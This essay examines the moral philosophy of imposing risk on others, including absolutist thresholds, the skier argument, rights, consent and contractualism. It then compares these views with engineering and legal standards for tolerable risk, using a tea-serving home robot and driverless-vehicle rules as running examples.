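Tarsney asks how likely each option is to reach each level of value. If one option is at least as likely as the other to reach every level, and more likely to reach some level, a rational person takes it. This is called stochastic dominance. Let *p* be the probability that the man promised. Painting is worth 20 or more only if he did promise, so it reaches that level with probability *p*, while the game reaches it with probability 1 − *p*. Painting is ahead at all the other levels that matter. It therefore dominates when

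*p* ≥ 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 0.5

Nobody had to choose this threshold, so it avoids the common complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. But it is so lenient that, as Tarsney admits, it would not stop a judge from punishing someone with a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. He treats it as a minimum, and an absolutist may add stricter requirements for graver wrongs. A tea robot that met only this minimum could scald the woman on almost half of its deliveries.

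Some absolutists restrict the ban to harm that a person intends. Under the doctrine of double effect, a pilot may never aim at civilians, but he may bomb a military target while foreseeing that some civilians will die, if the good is great enough. He presumably knows what he intends, even if he doesn't know whom he will kill. The restriction doesn't resolve the judge's case, because she intends to punish the man in the dock and is unsure only whether he is innocent. Huemer points out that the question of probability then returns. For the tea robot, the restriction removes the ban altogether, because nobody intends the scald and a rule about intended harm doesn't limit how often it may happen.

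### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that a threshold leads an absolutist into contradiction. As Tarsney retells their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Your moral theory requires you to kill a skier who is doing this on purpose, but absolutely forbids you to kill one who doesn't know he is doing it. You can't tell whether either skier is acting on purpose.

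With a limit of 10 per cent, chosen for illustration, the argument runs as follows:

1. You ought to shoot a skier to save ten people if the chance that he is innocent is below 10 per cent. Above 10 per cent, you must not shoot, whatever the benefit.
2. Each skier has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent.
3. So you ought to shoot the skier on the left, and you ought to shoot the skier on the right.
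4. If you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent. So you ought not to shoot both.
5. If you ought to do one thing and you ought to do another, you ought to do both.

Steps 3 and 5 together imply that you ought to shoot both skiers, which step 4 denies.

Huemer makes the same point about what is permissible. If it is fine to do A whether or not you do B, and fine to do B whether or not you do A, then it should be fine to do both. He includes "whether or not" because some acts interfere with each other. In his example, a bomb disposal officer can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets it off. Shooting one skier does not interfere with shooting the other in this way, because it has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

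A tea robot with a limit of 1 in 10,000 runs into the same problem on its second day, with its eleventh delivery.

The effect of ignoring improbable outcomes also depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory*. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a scald might consist of ten chances of 1 in a million each, for the left hand, the right hand, the lap and so on. A robot that ignored any risk below 1 in 500,000 would take the scald into account if it were treated as one outcome, but ignore it if it were treated as ten.

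### Replies to the skier argument

One reply, which rejects step 3, is that the two shots are not independent. Shooting the first skier uses up most of your 10 per cent, so you may no longer shoot the second. An engineer divides a risk budget among a machine's actions in a similar way. Huemer thinks this fails for a moral rule because there are too many acts to count. Suppose a court may run at most a 1 per cent risk of punishing an innocent person, and convicts only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 100,000. After about a thousand convictions, it has to stop. If each juror instead keeps a separate count, a defendant's fate depends on who is on the jury. Jurors who have never served before may convict at 95 per cent certainty, while those who took a chance in an earlier trial may need 99 per cent.

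Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reject step 4. They argue that a threshold avoids the contradiction if the ban rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own 8 per cent chance of being wrongly killed. Nobody faces a 15 per cent chance, so nobody can object to one, and you may shoot both.

Lee-Stronach replies that the solution works only if you owe a separate duty to each skier. If you owe a duty to innocent people in general, whoever they turn out to be, then the 15 per cent chance of killing one of them matters again. The solution also fails if groups can have rights of their own.

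Huemer notes that counting each person's risk separately doesn't solve the problem when the same person is exposed repeatedly. He thinks such cases are less common, but the tea robot is one of them. The woman receives all 3,650 deliveries in a year, so she bears the entire 3.6 per cent chance of a scald.

Huemer's main objection to a cap on individual risk is that it can favour a massacre over a small chance of one wrongful death. He imagines a cap of 10 per cent and a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save many more lives than it took.

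| Tactic | Highest chance that any one innocent person is killed | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The soldier may bomb the building but not shoot the brother, because only shooting him exceeds the cap. If his only options were to shoot the brother or destroy a city, the cap would require him to destroy the city. The example is far-fetched, but a similar one can be constructed for any cap, so a limit on each person's risk seems to need a second rule about total risk.

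Tarsney keeps the threshold but applies it only to single choices. He holds that a series of choices has no moral status of its own, and is right if each choice in it is right. So he too rejects step 4. Jackson and Smith anticipated a view like this and imagined a marksman good enough to hit both skiers with one bullet. They object that it would be strange if he were allowed to shoot both only by using two bullets. Tarsney answers that the marksman still makes two choices, one about each skier, even if he pulls the trigger once. But if the only possible shot hits both skiers or neither, he makes just one choice, and its 15 per cent risk exceeds the threshold. The marksman may therefore shoot both with one bullet only if he could also have shot each separately. Tarsney concedes that this is very counterintuitive, but accepts it as the least bad option.

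He mentions Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008) as another defence of a threshold against Jackson and Smith.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, take a different route, through orthodox expected utility theory. One way to do this is to put a ceiling on the total value of lesser goods, so that each extra cup of tea adds something but the total never passes some amount *B*. If a disabling burn has a disvalue of *H*, and *H* is greater than *B*, then no amount of tea can justify causing the burn for certain. A chance *p* of the burn is different, because enough tea can outweigh it if

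*p* < *B*/*H*

With *B* at 1,000 units and *H* at a million, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. This threshold replaces the fixed limit in step 1, and it needs no separate defense because it follows from how much the two things matter. The burn's weight is also finite.

The ceiling does not solve the skier problem by itself. Suppose two projects each have a 0.8 in 1,000 chance of causing the burn, and each would supply tea worth 990 units. The expected harm of each is 800, so each is permissible alone. Together they have an expected harm of about 1,600, while all the tea in the world is worth less than 1,000, so doing both is forbidden if we judge the projects together but allowed if we judge them one at a time. In his thesis, Lee-Stronach accepts that the approach needs a principled account of whether to judge single acts or whole sequences.

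He also argues that critics have criticized too many theories, because the problem arises only if a theory forbids an act regardless of the alternatives. Few real absolutists may believe this, since many of them could say that whether an act is wrong depends on the other acts available. A doctor who must harm one of two patients, for example, is in a different position from one who could leave both unharmed.

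Tarsney's argument against absolutism is harder to answer. Suppose someone may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand strangers may each do so independently, although it is almost certain (99.996 per cent) that at least one innocent person will die. If a thousand people may each do it once, one person may do it a thousand times during her life. She may presumably also do it a thousand times in one afternoon, or all at once by pressing a button. It shouldn't matter if the risks are then linked so that exactly ten innocent people die, or if she learns their names. But then she is knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolutist forbids.

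An absolutist has to reject one of these steps. Tarsney would reject the one that turns a thousand separate choices into a single choice, because he thinks the other steps are even harder to reject. An absolutist who instead rejects the step where the victims' names become known would be allowed to kill ten people as long as she avoids finding out who they are, which is an odd result.

### Great but finite weight

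Huemer's alternative avoids the skier problem. If causing a certain wrong has weight *W* against it, a probability *p* of causing it has weight *pW*. Suppose one act has a benefit *b*₁ and a risk *p*₁, and another has a benefit *b*₂ and a risk *p*₂. If both acts are worth their risk, then

*b*₁ + *b*₂ > (*p*₁ + *p*₂)*W*

If each of two acts is worth its risk, so is the pair, provided their benefits add together, because the chance that at least one goes wrong is never more than *p*₁ + *p*₂. Suppose killing an innocent skier is as bad as letting 50 people die. An 8 per cent chance of killing one is then as bad as letting 4 people die. Shooting a skier saves ten people, so you may shoot either skier or both.

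The drawback is that nothing remains strictly forbidden. With the same weight, you may shoot a skier you know to be innocent if doing so saves 51 people. Raising the weight to 5,000 or 5 million increases the number of people who must be saved, but some number will always be enough to justify the shooting. Huemer accepts this and sees no evidence that favours a strict ban over a very heavy weight. Tarsney thinks such a theory loses most of what set it apart from consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter.

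Giving injury a large weight also doesn't settle who should bear the risk. If the robot takes a short cut through the neighbour's kitchen, the woman's tea arrives hotter, but the neighbour might get scalded. Weighing permits this as long as the woman gains more than the neighbour can expect to lose. With a thousand tea drinkers, it could permit quite a high risk to the one neighbour. He may feel that their enjoyment of the tea is no reason to expose him to any risk.

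### Rights, compensation and consent

A theory of rights gives the neighbour a better reply, because a right protects a person even when others would gain from violating it. But rights are hard to apply to risks, which come in degrees. If the neighbour has a right only against being injured, then somebody who plays Russian roulette with his head and hits an empty chamber has not violated it. If he has a right against any risk of injury, nobody may drive past his house, because driving always carries some risk. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, and Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff discuss it in their 2012 survey, *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*.

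The obvious compromise is to give people a right against risks above a certain level. Robert Nozick, who raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), considered a level that falls as the harm gets worse, but saw no principled way for a natural-rights theory to set that level. As Lee-Stronach reports, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Dennis McKerlie concluded in the 1980s that people have no right against the imposition of risk. David McCarthy disagreed in 1997, arguing that such rights are compatible with orthodox decision theory.

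Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, blames the puzzles on the usual idea of risk rather than on the idea of rights. He distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be, where a normal harm is one that needs no special explanation. If a robot with a known wobble spills the tea, the spill needs no special explanation, but a lamp falling into the cup would. A rule based on normality has an advantage in the skier argument, because a long series of abnormal accidents doesn't become normal when considered together. However, no result of a fair lottery needs a special explanation, so a lottery that scalds one ticket holder in a million would seem to impose a serious risk on every one of them, which is hard to believe.

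Nozick considered another condition, that people may do certain risky things if they compensate anyone they injure. If $5,000 is fair compensation for a scald, the tea robot's maker should expect to pay about $180 a year for each home, which it could add to the price. This works well for a scald that heals but not for a fatal burn, because the victim is dead and can't receive the money. Nozick also saw that a promise of compensation doesn't remove fear. If people could assault one another and pay afterwards, many who were never assaulted would still be afraid, and nobody would owe them anything. He thought compensation could also be owed to people who are forbidden to take a risk. If the law forbids someone with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure, he loses something that others enjoy, and those who benefit from the ban should make up for his disadvantage.

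If the person at risk consents, nobody has to put a price on the injury. The woman asked for the tea, and if she knows how often the robot spills it, she seems to have no complaint when it does. But her consent doesn't cover the visitor in the next chair or the neighbour. She may also agree to the risk of one cup without realizing how much that risk adds up over a year. If everybody exposed to a risk had to agree to it, a single pedestrian could stop all the traffic in a city by refusing. Some philosophers rely instead on hypothetical consent, which is what people would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. That is easier to obtain, but it doesn't show that anyone has actually agreed to the risk.

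In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson tries to allow ordinary life while keeping a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which other considerations can override. He proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Two neighbours who both drive expose each other to a small risk every day without asking permission, but each gains more from being able to drive than he loses from the other's driving. If a factory blows fumes over a village and sells its goods elsewhere, the villagers get no such advantage in return, even if the goods are worth more than the damage.

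This explains the neighbour's complaint about the short cut rather well. The exchange may be fair if he has a robot that may cut through the woman's kitchen in turn, but it probably isn't if he has no use for one. It is hard to decide what belongs to the exchange, though, because a neighbour without a robot might still benefit from a society in which old people can live at home. Lee-Stronach objects that Hansson does not explain what it means for a risk to be part of a system. The definition matters because almost anyone gets some advantage from a system drawn widely enough, while every risk is unfair to somebody if the system is drawn narrowly enough.

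### Before or after anyone knows who is hurt

In T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version of contractualism, whether an action is permissible depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. Contractualists consider each person's objection separately, so a thousand people's headaches can't add up to outweigh one person's death. They therefore need to know how strong a single person's objection to a risk is, and they disagree about when to measure it.

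On the *ex ante* view, the strength of a person's objection to a risk depends only on her chance of being hurt, as judged before the action. On the *ex post* view, it depends on the harm to whoever is eventually hurt, even if nobody knows beforehand who that will be.

Suppose a software update would spare each of 100,000 robot owners one minor scald but cause one of them a disabling burn, which is as bad as 10,000 minor scalds. In one version, each owner has a 1 in 100,000 chance of the burn. In the other, the victim is certain to be Mrs Hill, whose grip confuses the robot. The harm is the same in both versions.

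If the burn could fall on anyone, each owner's *ex ante* objection is

10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 minor scalds

which is less than the one minor scald she is spared. The update is in everyone's interest beforehand, and nobody can reasonably reject it. If the burn is sure to fall on Mrs Hill, her objection is worth 10,000 minor scalds, against one for each other owner, and the company must not install the update. On the *ex post* view, it must not install it in either case, because somebody will end up with an objection as strong as hers. A weighing rule adds up the scalds and permits it in both, since 100,000 is more than 10,000.

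Johann Frick defended the *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), where his main example is a choice between vaccines for a million children. The view has a clear advantage in such cases. Almost any widely used vaccine, road or aeroplane eventually kills someone, and the benefit to each of the others may be small, so an *ex post* contractualist has trouble permitting any of them. She can give the victim's objection less weight if it is uncertain whether anyone will be hurt, but with enough users that uncertainty disappears.

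However, the *ex ante* view gives the company a reason not to identify Mrs Hill, even if it could do so from its customer records. As long as it hasn't identified her, every owner seems to face the same small risk and the update is permissible. A defender of the view can reply that the company must use information it could easily get, but then has to say how hard the company must look. Huemer's war example is also a problem for this view. Judged by the risks beforehand, the strongest objection to any of the three tactics comes from the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, so the view seems to imply that destroying a city is better than shooting him.

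Lotteries raise a further worry. Suppose the company draws lots among its 100,000 customers and forces the loser to test a dangerous arm. If the test made the robots much safer, each customer might gain from the plan beforehand. Frick answers that a plan with several stages must be justifiable at every stage. Once the company has drawn a name, it would have to injure a known person against her will, and she can reject that. The update whose victim is unknown has no such stage, because nobody ever decides to hurt a particular owner.

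### The paralysis argument

The risks discussed so far are of injuries that an action might cause fairly directly. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen, in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), consider the effects of ordinary actions over centuries. If someone drives to the shops, other drivers reach their destinations a few seconds earlier or later. This changes who meets whom and when people conceive children, and a child conceived at a different moment is a different person. Eventually, the trip leads to many deaths that would not otherwise have happened and prevents many others.

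Nobody can predict these effects, so one should expect as many lives saved as lost. For a consequentialist they cancel out. But many other moral theories hold that the reason against causing harm is stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit, and that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Suppose, for illustration, that the trip can be expected to cause three deaths and prevent three, and that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one. The total is then

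3 − 2 × 3 = −3 lives

which no amount of shopping can justify. If the driver stays at home, people also die in the future, but she has only allowed those deaths. She should therefore do as little as possible. The argument does not need an absolute ban or infinite weight. It needs only a finite extra weight for harms that one causes.

One possible reply is that the driver isn't responsible for harms that come about through other people's free choices. If her trip delays a man who later becomes a father, and his great-grandson kills somebody, the great-grandson is responsible for the killing. This would clear her of responsibility for a large share of the harms, though probably not all, because some future deaths, such as those in accidents, involve no wrongdoer to blame instead.

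An *ex ante* contractualist replies instead that, before the trip, any given person is as likely to gain from its remote effects as to lose, so nobody has an objection to it. This seems natural for effects that no one can foresee. But whenever the victims are unknown and everybody's chances are balanced, it means giving up the idea that harms count for more than benefits. The reply is also awkward to apply to people who will exist only if the driver makes the trip, since they have no chances to compare if she stays at home.

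MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising response is to accept a demanding duty to help people in the distant future. If some actions can be expected to do the future much more good than harm, the good can outweigh the harm even when the harm is given extra weight, and one should take those actions rather than do nothing. This avoids paralysis but leaves little room for ordinary errands. Others may take the paralysis conclusion as evidence that only foreseeable harms deserve extra weight, which is closer to how people usually think about responsibility.

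### What each view requires of a limit

A designer who relies on consent has to tell the woman what she is agreeing to. The useful figure is her 3.6 per cent chance of a scald in a year, rather than the 1 in 100,000 chance for each cup. She must also be able to refuse. Visitors have not agreed to the risk, so the robot needs a separate limit for them. It might keep the tea out of their reach until somebody asks whether they accept the risk.

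If anyone exposed to a risk should also benefit from it, a robot that brings a woman hot tea meets that requirement for her. She gets the tea, and she is less likely to be scalded than if she carried the cup herself. Her grandson, who plays on the floor beside her chair, may also be scalded but gets neither benefit. The designer could look for a wider exchange of risks and benefits that includes him, but it would be simpler to have the robot wait until he has moved.

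A cap on individual risk protects both of them without anyone having to work out who benefits. It must limit a person's total risk over a period, not the risk of each delivery. Regulators use caps of this kind, and some make them stricter for people who have not chosen the risk. Under a cap of 1 per cent a year, the open cup is too dangerous for her, but the lid lowers her risk to about 0.4 per cent. If she says that she knows the risk and hates drinking through a lid, a designer who cares most about consent would let her take it off, while one who believes in the cap would not.

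## How safety standards and laws set an acceptable level of risk

Safety standards allow a machine to carry some risk of harm. In their 2014 guide, ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a robot can count as safe even if it will injure some of the people who use it. They mention absolute safety only as an ideal that drafters have to balance against what is achievable. They call it a misunderstanding to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, as many people do. They advise drafters to avoid the word where it adds nothing and to write "slip resistant floor-covering", for example, instead of "safe floor-covering".

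Much then depends on the tolerable risk, for which the guide gives no figure. According to ISO/IEC, the level can come from society's current values, the demands on the product, or factors such as cost and fitness for purpose. It can also change. If someone invents a cheap cup that cannot tip over, an ordinary cup may stop being tolerable even though it is no more dangerous than before. The setting matters too. A factory can train its workers and require them to wear gloves, but an elderly woman drinking tea can't be required to wear them.

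### The risk loop for machinery

ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery risk, sets out a procedure that designers repeat for each hazard, and ISO/IEC describe a similar procedure for products in general. The designer of the tea robot first identifies who will use it and how they will behave, including misuse that the maker can foresee, such as a grandson climbing on the robot for a ride. The designer then lists the hazards at every stage of the robot's life, from unpacking to disposal, including the hot tea, the arm, the battery and the robot's weight on the stairs. For each hazard, the designer estimates how severe and how probable the harm could be, and compares the result with the tolerable level of risk.

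If the risk is too high, the designer must look for remedies in a fixed order. Design changes come first, such as making the robot serve tea too cool to scald quickly. Guards and protective devices come next, such as a lid on the cup or a sensor that stops the arm when the cup tilts. Warnings and instructions come last. This order puts the most lasting remedies first. Cooler tea protects the woman whatever she does, but a sensor can break, she can take off the lid, and she may never read the manual. ISO and IEC don't let a maker substitute a warning for a design change or guard that it could reasonably have provided.

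After each remedy, the designer estimates the risk again and checks that the remedy has not created a new one. A lid prevents nine scalds in ten, but it also hides the steam, so the woman may burn her mouth on tea that she would otherwise have left to cool. The designer repeats this process until the residual risk is tolerable. The process does not define a tolerable level, and regulators and engineers have four main ways of choosing one.

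### Caps on the risk of death

The best-known caps come from Britain. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. According to the document HSE wrote in response, he wanted the guidelines to be based on public opinion. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach from nuclear power to all kinds of work.

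HSE regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for workers, apart from fairly exceptional groups. For members of the public, who bear the risk for the sake of society as a whole, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE calls a risk of death below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable" for both workers and the public. A risk between these levels is "tolerable", which for HSE means that society will live with it for its benefits, as long as it is properly controlled. ISO/IEC, by contrast, treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms.

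HSE derived the upper limits for the activities that are hardest to control, in line with international agreements. It justified the lower figure, a 1 in a million risk of death per year, by comparing it with other risks. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in any year is roughly 1 in 100, and an extra 1 in a million increases that by one part in 10,000. Electricity kills about 1 person in a million a year in Britain, but HSE notes that it saves many more lives by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

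These caps cover only deaths. To compare the tea robot with them, suppose that 1 scald in 10,000 kills an elderly person (again an illustrative figure). The woman's chance of dying from a scald in a year is then

3,650 × 1/100,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in 270,000

This is well below the limit for the public but above the broadly acceptable level. With the lid, her chance falls to about 1 in 2.7 million, which is broadly acceptable.

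### As far as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when those risks are already below the upper limit. The Court of Appeal interpreted this phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Under its interpretation, an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

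For the tea robot, suppose preventing a scald is worth $5,000. The lid prevents about 0.033 scalds a year, worth $164. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the maker has to supply the lid unless it costs more than about $490 a year. A steadier arm that prevented all the remaining scalds would be worth about $18 a year, so the maker could refuse to fit one that cost $2,000 a year.

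This calculation differs from the weighing rule in two ways. It compares the cost of a precaution with the risk, without considering whether the benefit of the tea justifies the risk of a scald. It also favours safety, because a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than it saves. HSE combines the calculation with an upper limit on risk, because it considers some risks intolerable whatever the benefits.

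In practice, an employer can't always justify leaving out a precaution by calculating that the risk is low. HSE starts from recognised good practice, whatever the estimated risk in the particular case. If good practice calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, the machine must have one even when someone uses it for only a minute.

### No worse than the existing system

French railway engineers use a principle called *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new transport system must carry no more risk overall than an equivalent system already in service. The principle allows trade-offs between hazards, so a driverless metro could have slightly more accidents at its doors if it had enough fewer collisions to offset them.

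The principle doesn't require an agreed figure for tolerable risk, but it does require an alternative to compare the robot with. The woman has a 1 in 20,000 chance of scalding herself when she carries her own tea, so the robot passes easily if she would otherwise carry all ten cups. It would fail if the alternative were a careful nurse who scalded her on only 1 delivery in 200,000. The principle also takes past practice as its standard, which is reasonable for a railway only if its safety record is already good.

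### A small share of background mortality

German railway engineers developed a criterion called minimum endogenous mortality. It starts with the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15. The 1999 edition of EN 50126, a European railway standard that describes the method, puts their death rate at about 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system must not add noticeably to this rate. Since people are exposed to many systems at once, the method allows each one about a twentieth of the total:

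1/20 × 2/10,000 = 1/100,000 deaths per person per year

It also extends the limit to injuries, at 1 in 10,000 a year for serious ones and 1 in 1,000 for light ones. The tea robot meets the limit on deaths. But the woman's chance of a scald is 3.6 per cent a year, and if most scalds count as light injuries, that is 36 times the limit. Even with the lid, her chance of a scald is between three and four times the limit.

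The four methods give different verdicts on the same robot:

| Method | Open cup | Cup with lid |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's cap on deaths among the public | Passes | Passes |
| Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable | Fails, because a lid is cheap | Passes |
| No worse than carrying the tea herself | Passes | Passes |
| Share of background mortality | Fails on light injuries | Fails on light injuries |

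Much of the disagreement between the methods arises because the cap covers only fatal injuries and the mortality method leaves out the woman's alternative. Without the robot, she would suffer five times as many scalds.

These calculations concern the risk to one person. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents at major industrial sites that could kill many people at once. It considers the risk intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a cluster of fuel and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit other kinds of accident, but home robots could also harm many people at once, because a faulty software update could make thousands of them spill tea at the same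 time.

### Reliability targets for protective functions

Engineers also set numerical targets for safety functions, the parts of a machine that protect people, such as the sensor, electronics and brake that together stop an arm when somebody comes too close. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, grades them by performance level (PL). For functions that run continuously or are needed often, both scales depend on the rate of dangerous failures, those that leave the function unable to protect anyone.

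| Less than one dangerous failure in | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | – | PL a |
| 100,000 hours | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 330,000 hours | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 1 million hours | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10 million hours | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 100 million hours | SIL 4 | – |

ISO 13849 lets the designer choose the grade by judging whether the likely injury is slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether they could avoid it. If the woman is often within reach and cannot dodge the spill, a sensor that stops a tilting cup needs PL c for a slight scald and PL e for one that leaves a lasting scar. PL e allows about a thirtieth as many failures as PL c, so the reliability required of the sensor depends heavily on where the line between slight and serious injury is drawn.

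The target rates are not rates of injury. Suppose a function has one dangerous failure per million hours. A year of continuous running has 8,760 hours, so the chance of at least one failure in a year is

1 − exp(−8,760/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0087

or about 0.9 per cent. For somebody to get hurt, a person must also be within reach and fail to avoid the contact. Suppose the function limits the speed of the tea robot's arm, and a failure makes the arm lurch once and then shut down. If the woman is within reach a tenth of the time and gets out of the way on half of those occasions, her chance of injury is

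0.0087 × 1/10 × 1/2 ≈ 0.00044

or about 1 in 2,300 a year. If the robot runs for only two hours a day, it is about 1 in 27,000.

This multiplication can underestimate the risk. A broken proximity sensor may have no effect until the woman next leans towards the arm, which might be days later. If nobody has noticed the fault by then, the arm could injure her even though she was out of reach when the sensor broke. The standards therefore give credit for self-tests that find hidden faults, and a robot that checks its sensor before every delivery is much safer than one whose sensor is checked only at its yearly service.

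A robot can also injure someone while every safety function works. If its software mistakes the woman's lap for a table, a perfectly reliable force limiter won't stop it from pouring tea there. The failure rates in these standards mainly cover random hardware failures. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards address its errors by prescribing methods of design, review and testing, and the grade determines how strict those methods must be. A low failure rate for the brakes therefore leaves much of the risk unmeasured in a robot that has learned its behaviour from data.

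Aviation has the best-known target of this sort. Regulators require every catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most of those on board, to have an average probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, explains the origin of the figure. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the rate equally among them:

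1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year can then expect each of these failures about once a century. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This gives passengers some protection if an estimate of probability is wrong.

### Driverless vehicles

Legislators have had to decide how safe a machine must be before it may drive without a human. The European Union has come closest to giving a number. The European Commission's (2022) rules for approving fully automated vehicles require the manufacturer to show that its vehicle is free of "unreasonable safety risks" compared with similar transport services. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers, and the state of technology.

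A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is still reasonable. At the indicative rate, 10,000 driverless taxis each running 12 hours a day would be involved in about four deaths a year. That rate is a tenth of the human death rate that the inventors of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety used, but 100 times the rate they accepted for sensing errors.

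The rules are more precise about which crashes a car must avoid. If a vehicle or cyclist cuts in front of it, the car must prevent a collision whenever the time left before impact is greater than

*v*/(2*b*) + *r* + *d*/2

Here *v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the other road user, *b* is its deceleration when braking, *r* is the time it takes to start braking, and *d* is the time the brakes take to reach full strength. With the values in the rules (6 metres per second squared for *b*, 0.1 seconds for *r* and 0.3 seconds for *d*), a car closing at 60 kilometres per hour must avoid the crash if it has more than 1.64 seconds. With less time, it may only be able to reduce the impact. A car travelling at any speed up to 60 kilometres per hour must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at a walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must at least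 cut its speed by 20 kilometres per hour before impact.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but left the footnote unchanged. It added a much stricter requirement for cars that park themselves. At speeds of up to 30 kilometres per hour, such a car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its direction of travel, without the usual exception for those who appear too late. No moving car can meet this requirement literally, because a child could jump out half a metre in front of it. In practice, the approval authority will judge the car by test scenarios. A ban on all collisions makes more sense in a car park than on a motorway, since a car can crawl between parked cars without holding up much traffic.

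Britain defines acceptable risk for automated vehicles by comparison with human drivers, without setting a numerical limit. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in a section headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to draw up principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles in June 2026. Its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says that expecting zero collisions is unrealistic, and explains that a careful and competent driver is a higher standard than an average driver.

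The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Too few driverless vehicles operate in Britain to produce statistically meaningful results, human accident rates differ between kinds of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Crash statistics are also available only after the vehicles are on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

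The department expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a machine can pass every test of ordinary driving and still make a mistake that no careful person would make. The consultation paper acknowledges that automated vehicles may introduce different risks. It cites results from the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, but these results cover only one company in the United States. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027.

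On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation on driverless vehicles that sets a similar standard internationally, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. They do this mainly with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and with audits and continued monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs also reported that one of the drafting group's leaders said the regulation relies on these more than on strict tests with pass marks.

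The sources give different dates for when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said this was expected about a month after adoption, while the British consultation paper gave early 2027. The later date seems more likely for the regulation itself, because countries normally have six months to object. According to a notification from the United Nations (2026), the regulation will not apply in countries that reject it or choose not to apply it from that date.

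### Robots and learned software

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires a risk assessment of the whole application instead of the robot alone. To explain why, ISO notes that an arm carrying a small hot metal bolt can be more dangerous than one carrying a large box of paper tissues. A compulsory annex specifies how well safety functions must perform. The previous edition normally required less than one dangerous failure per million hours and a design in which no single fault disables the function. The standard also covers the distance a robot must keep from people and, in guidance, the force of any contact. None of these provisions sets a permitted probability of injury for each movement. Neither this standard nor ISO 25785-1, which is being prepared for legged machines, covers robots in the home.

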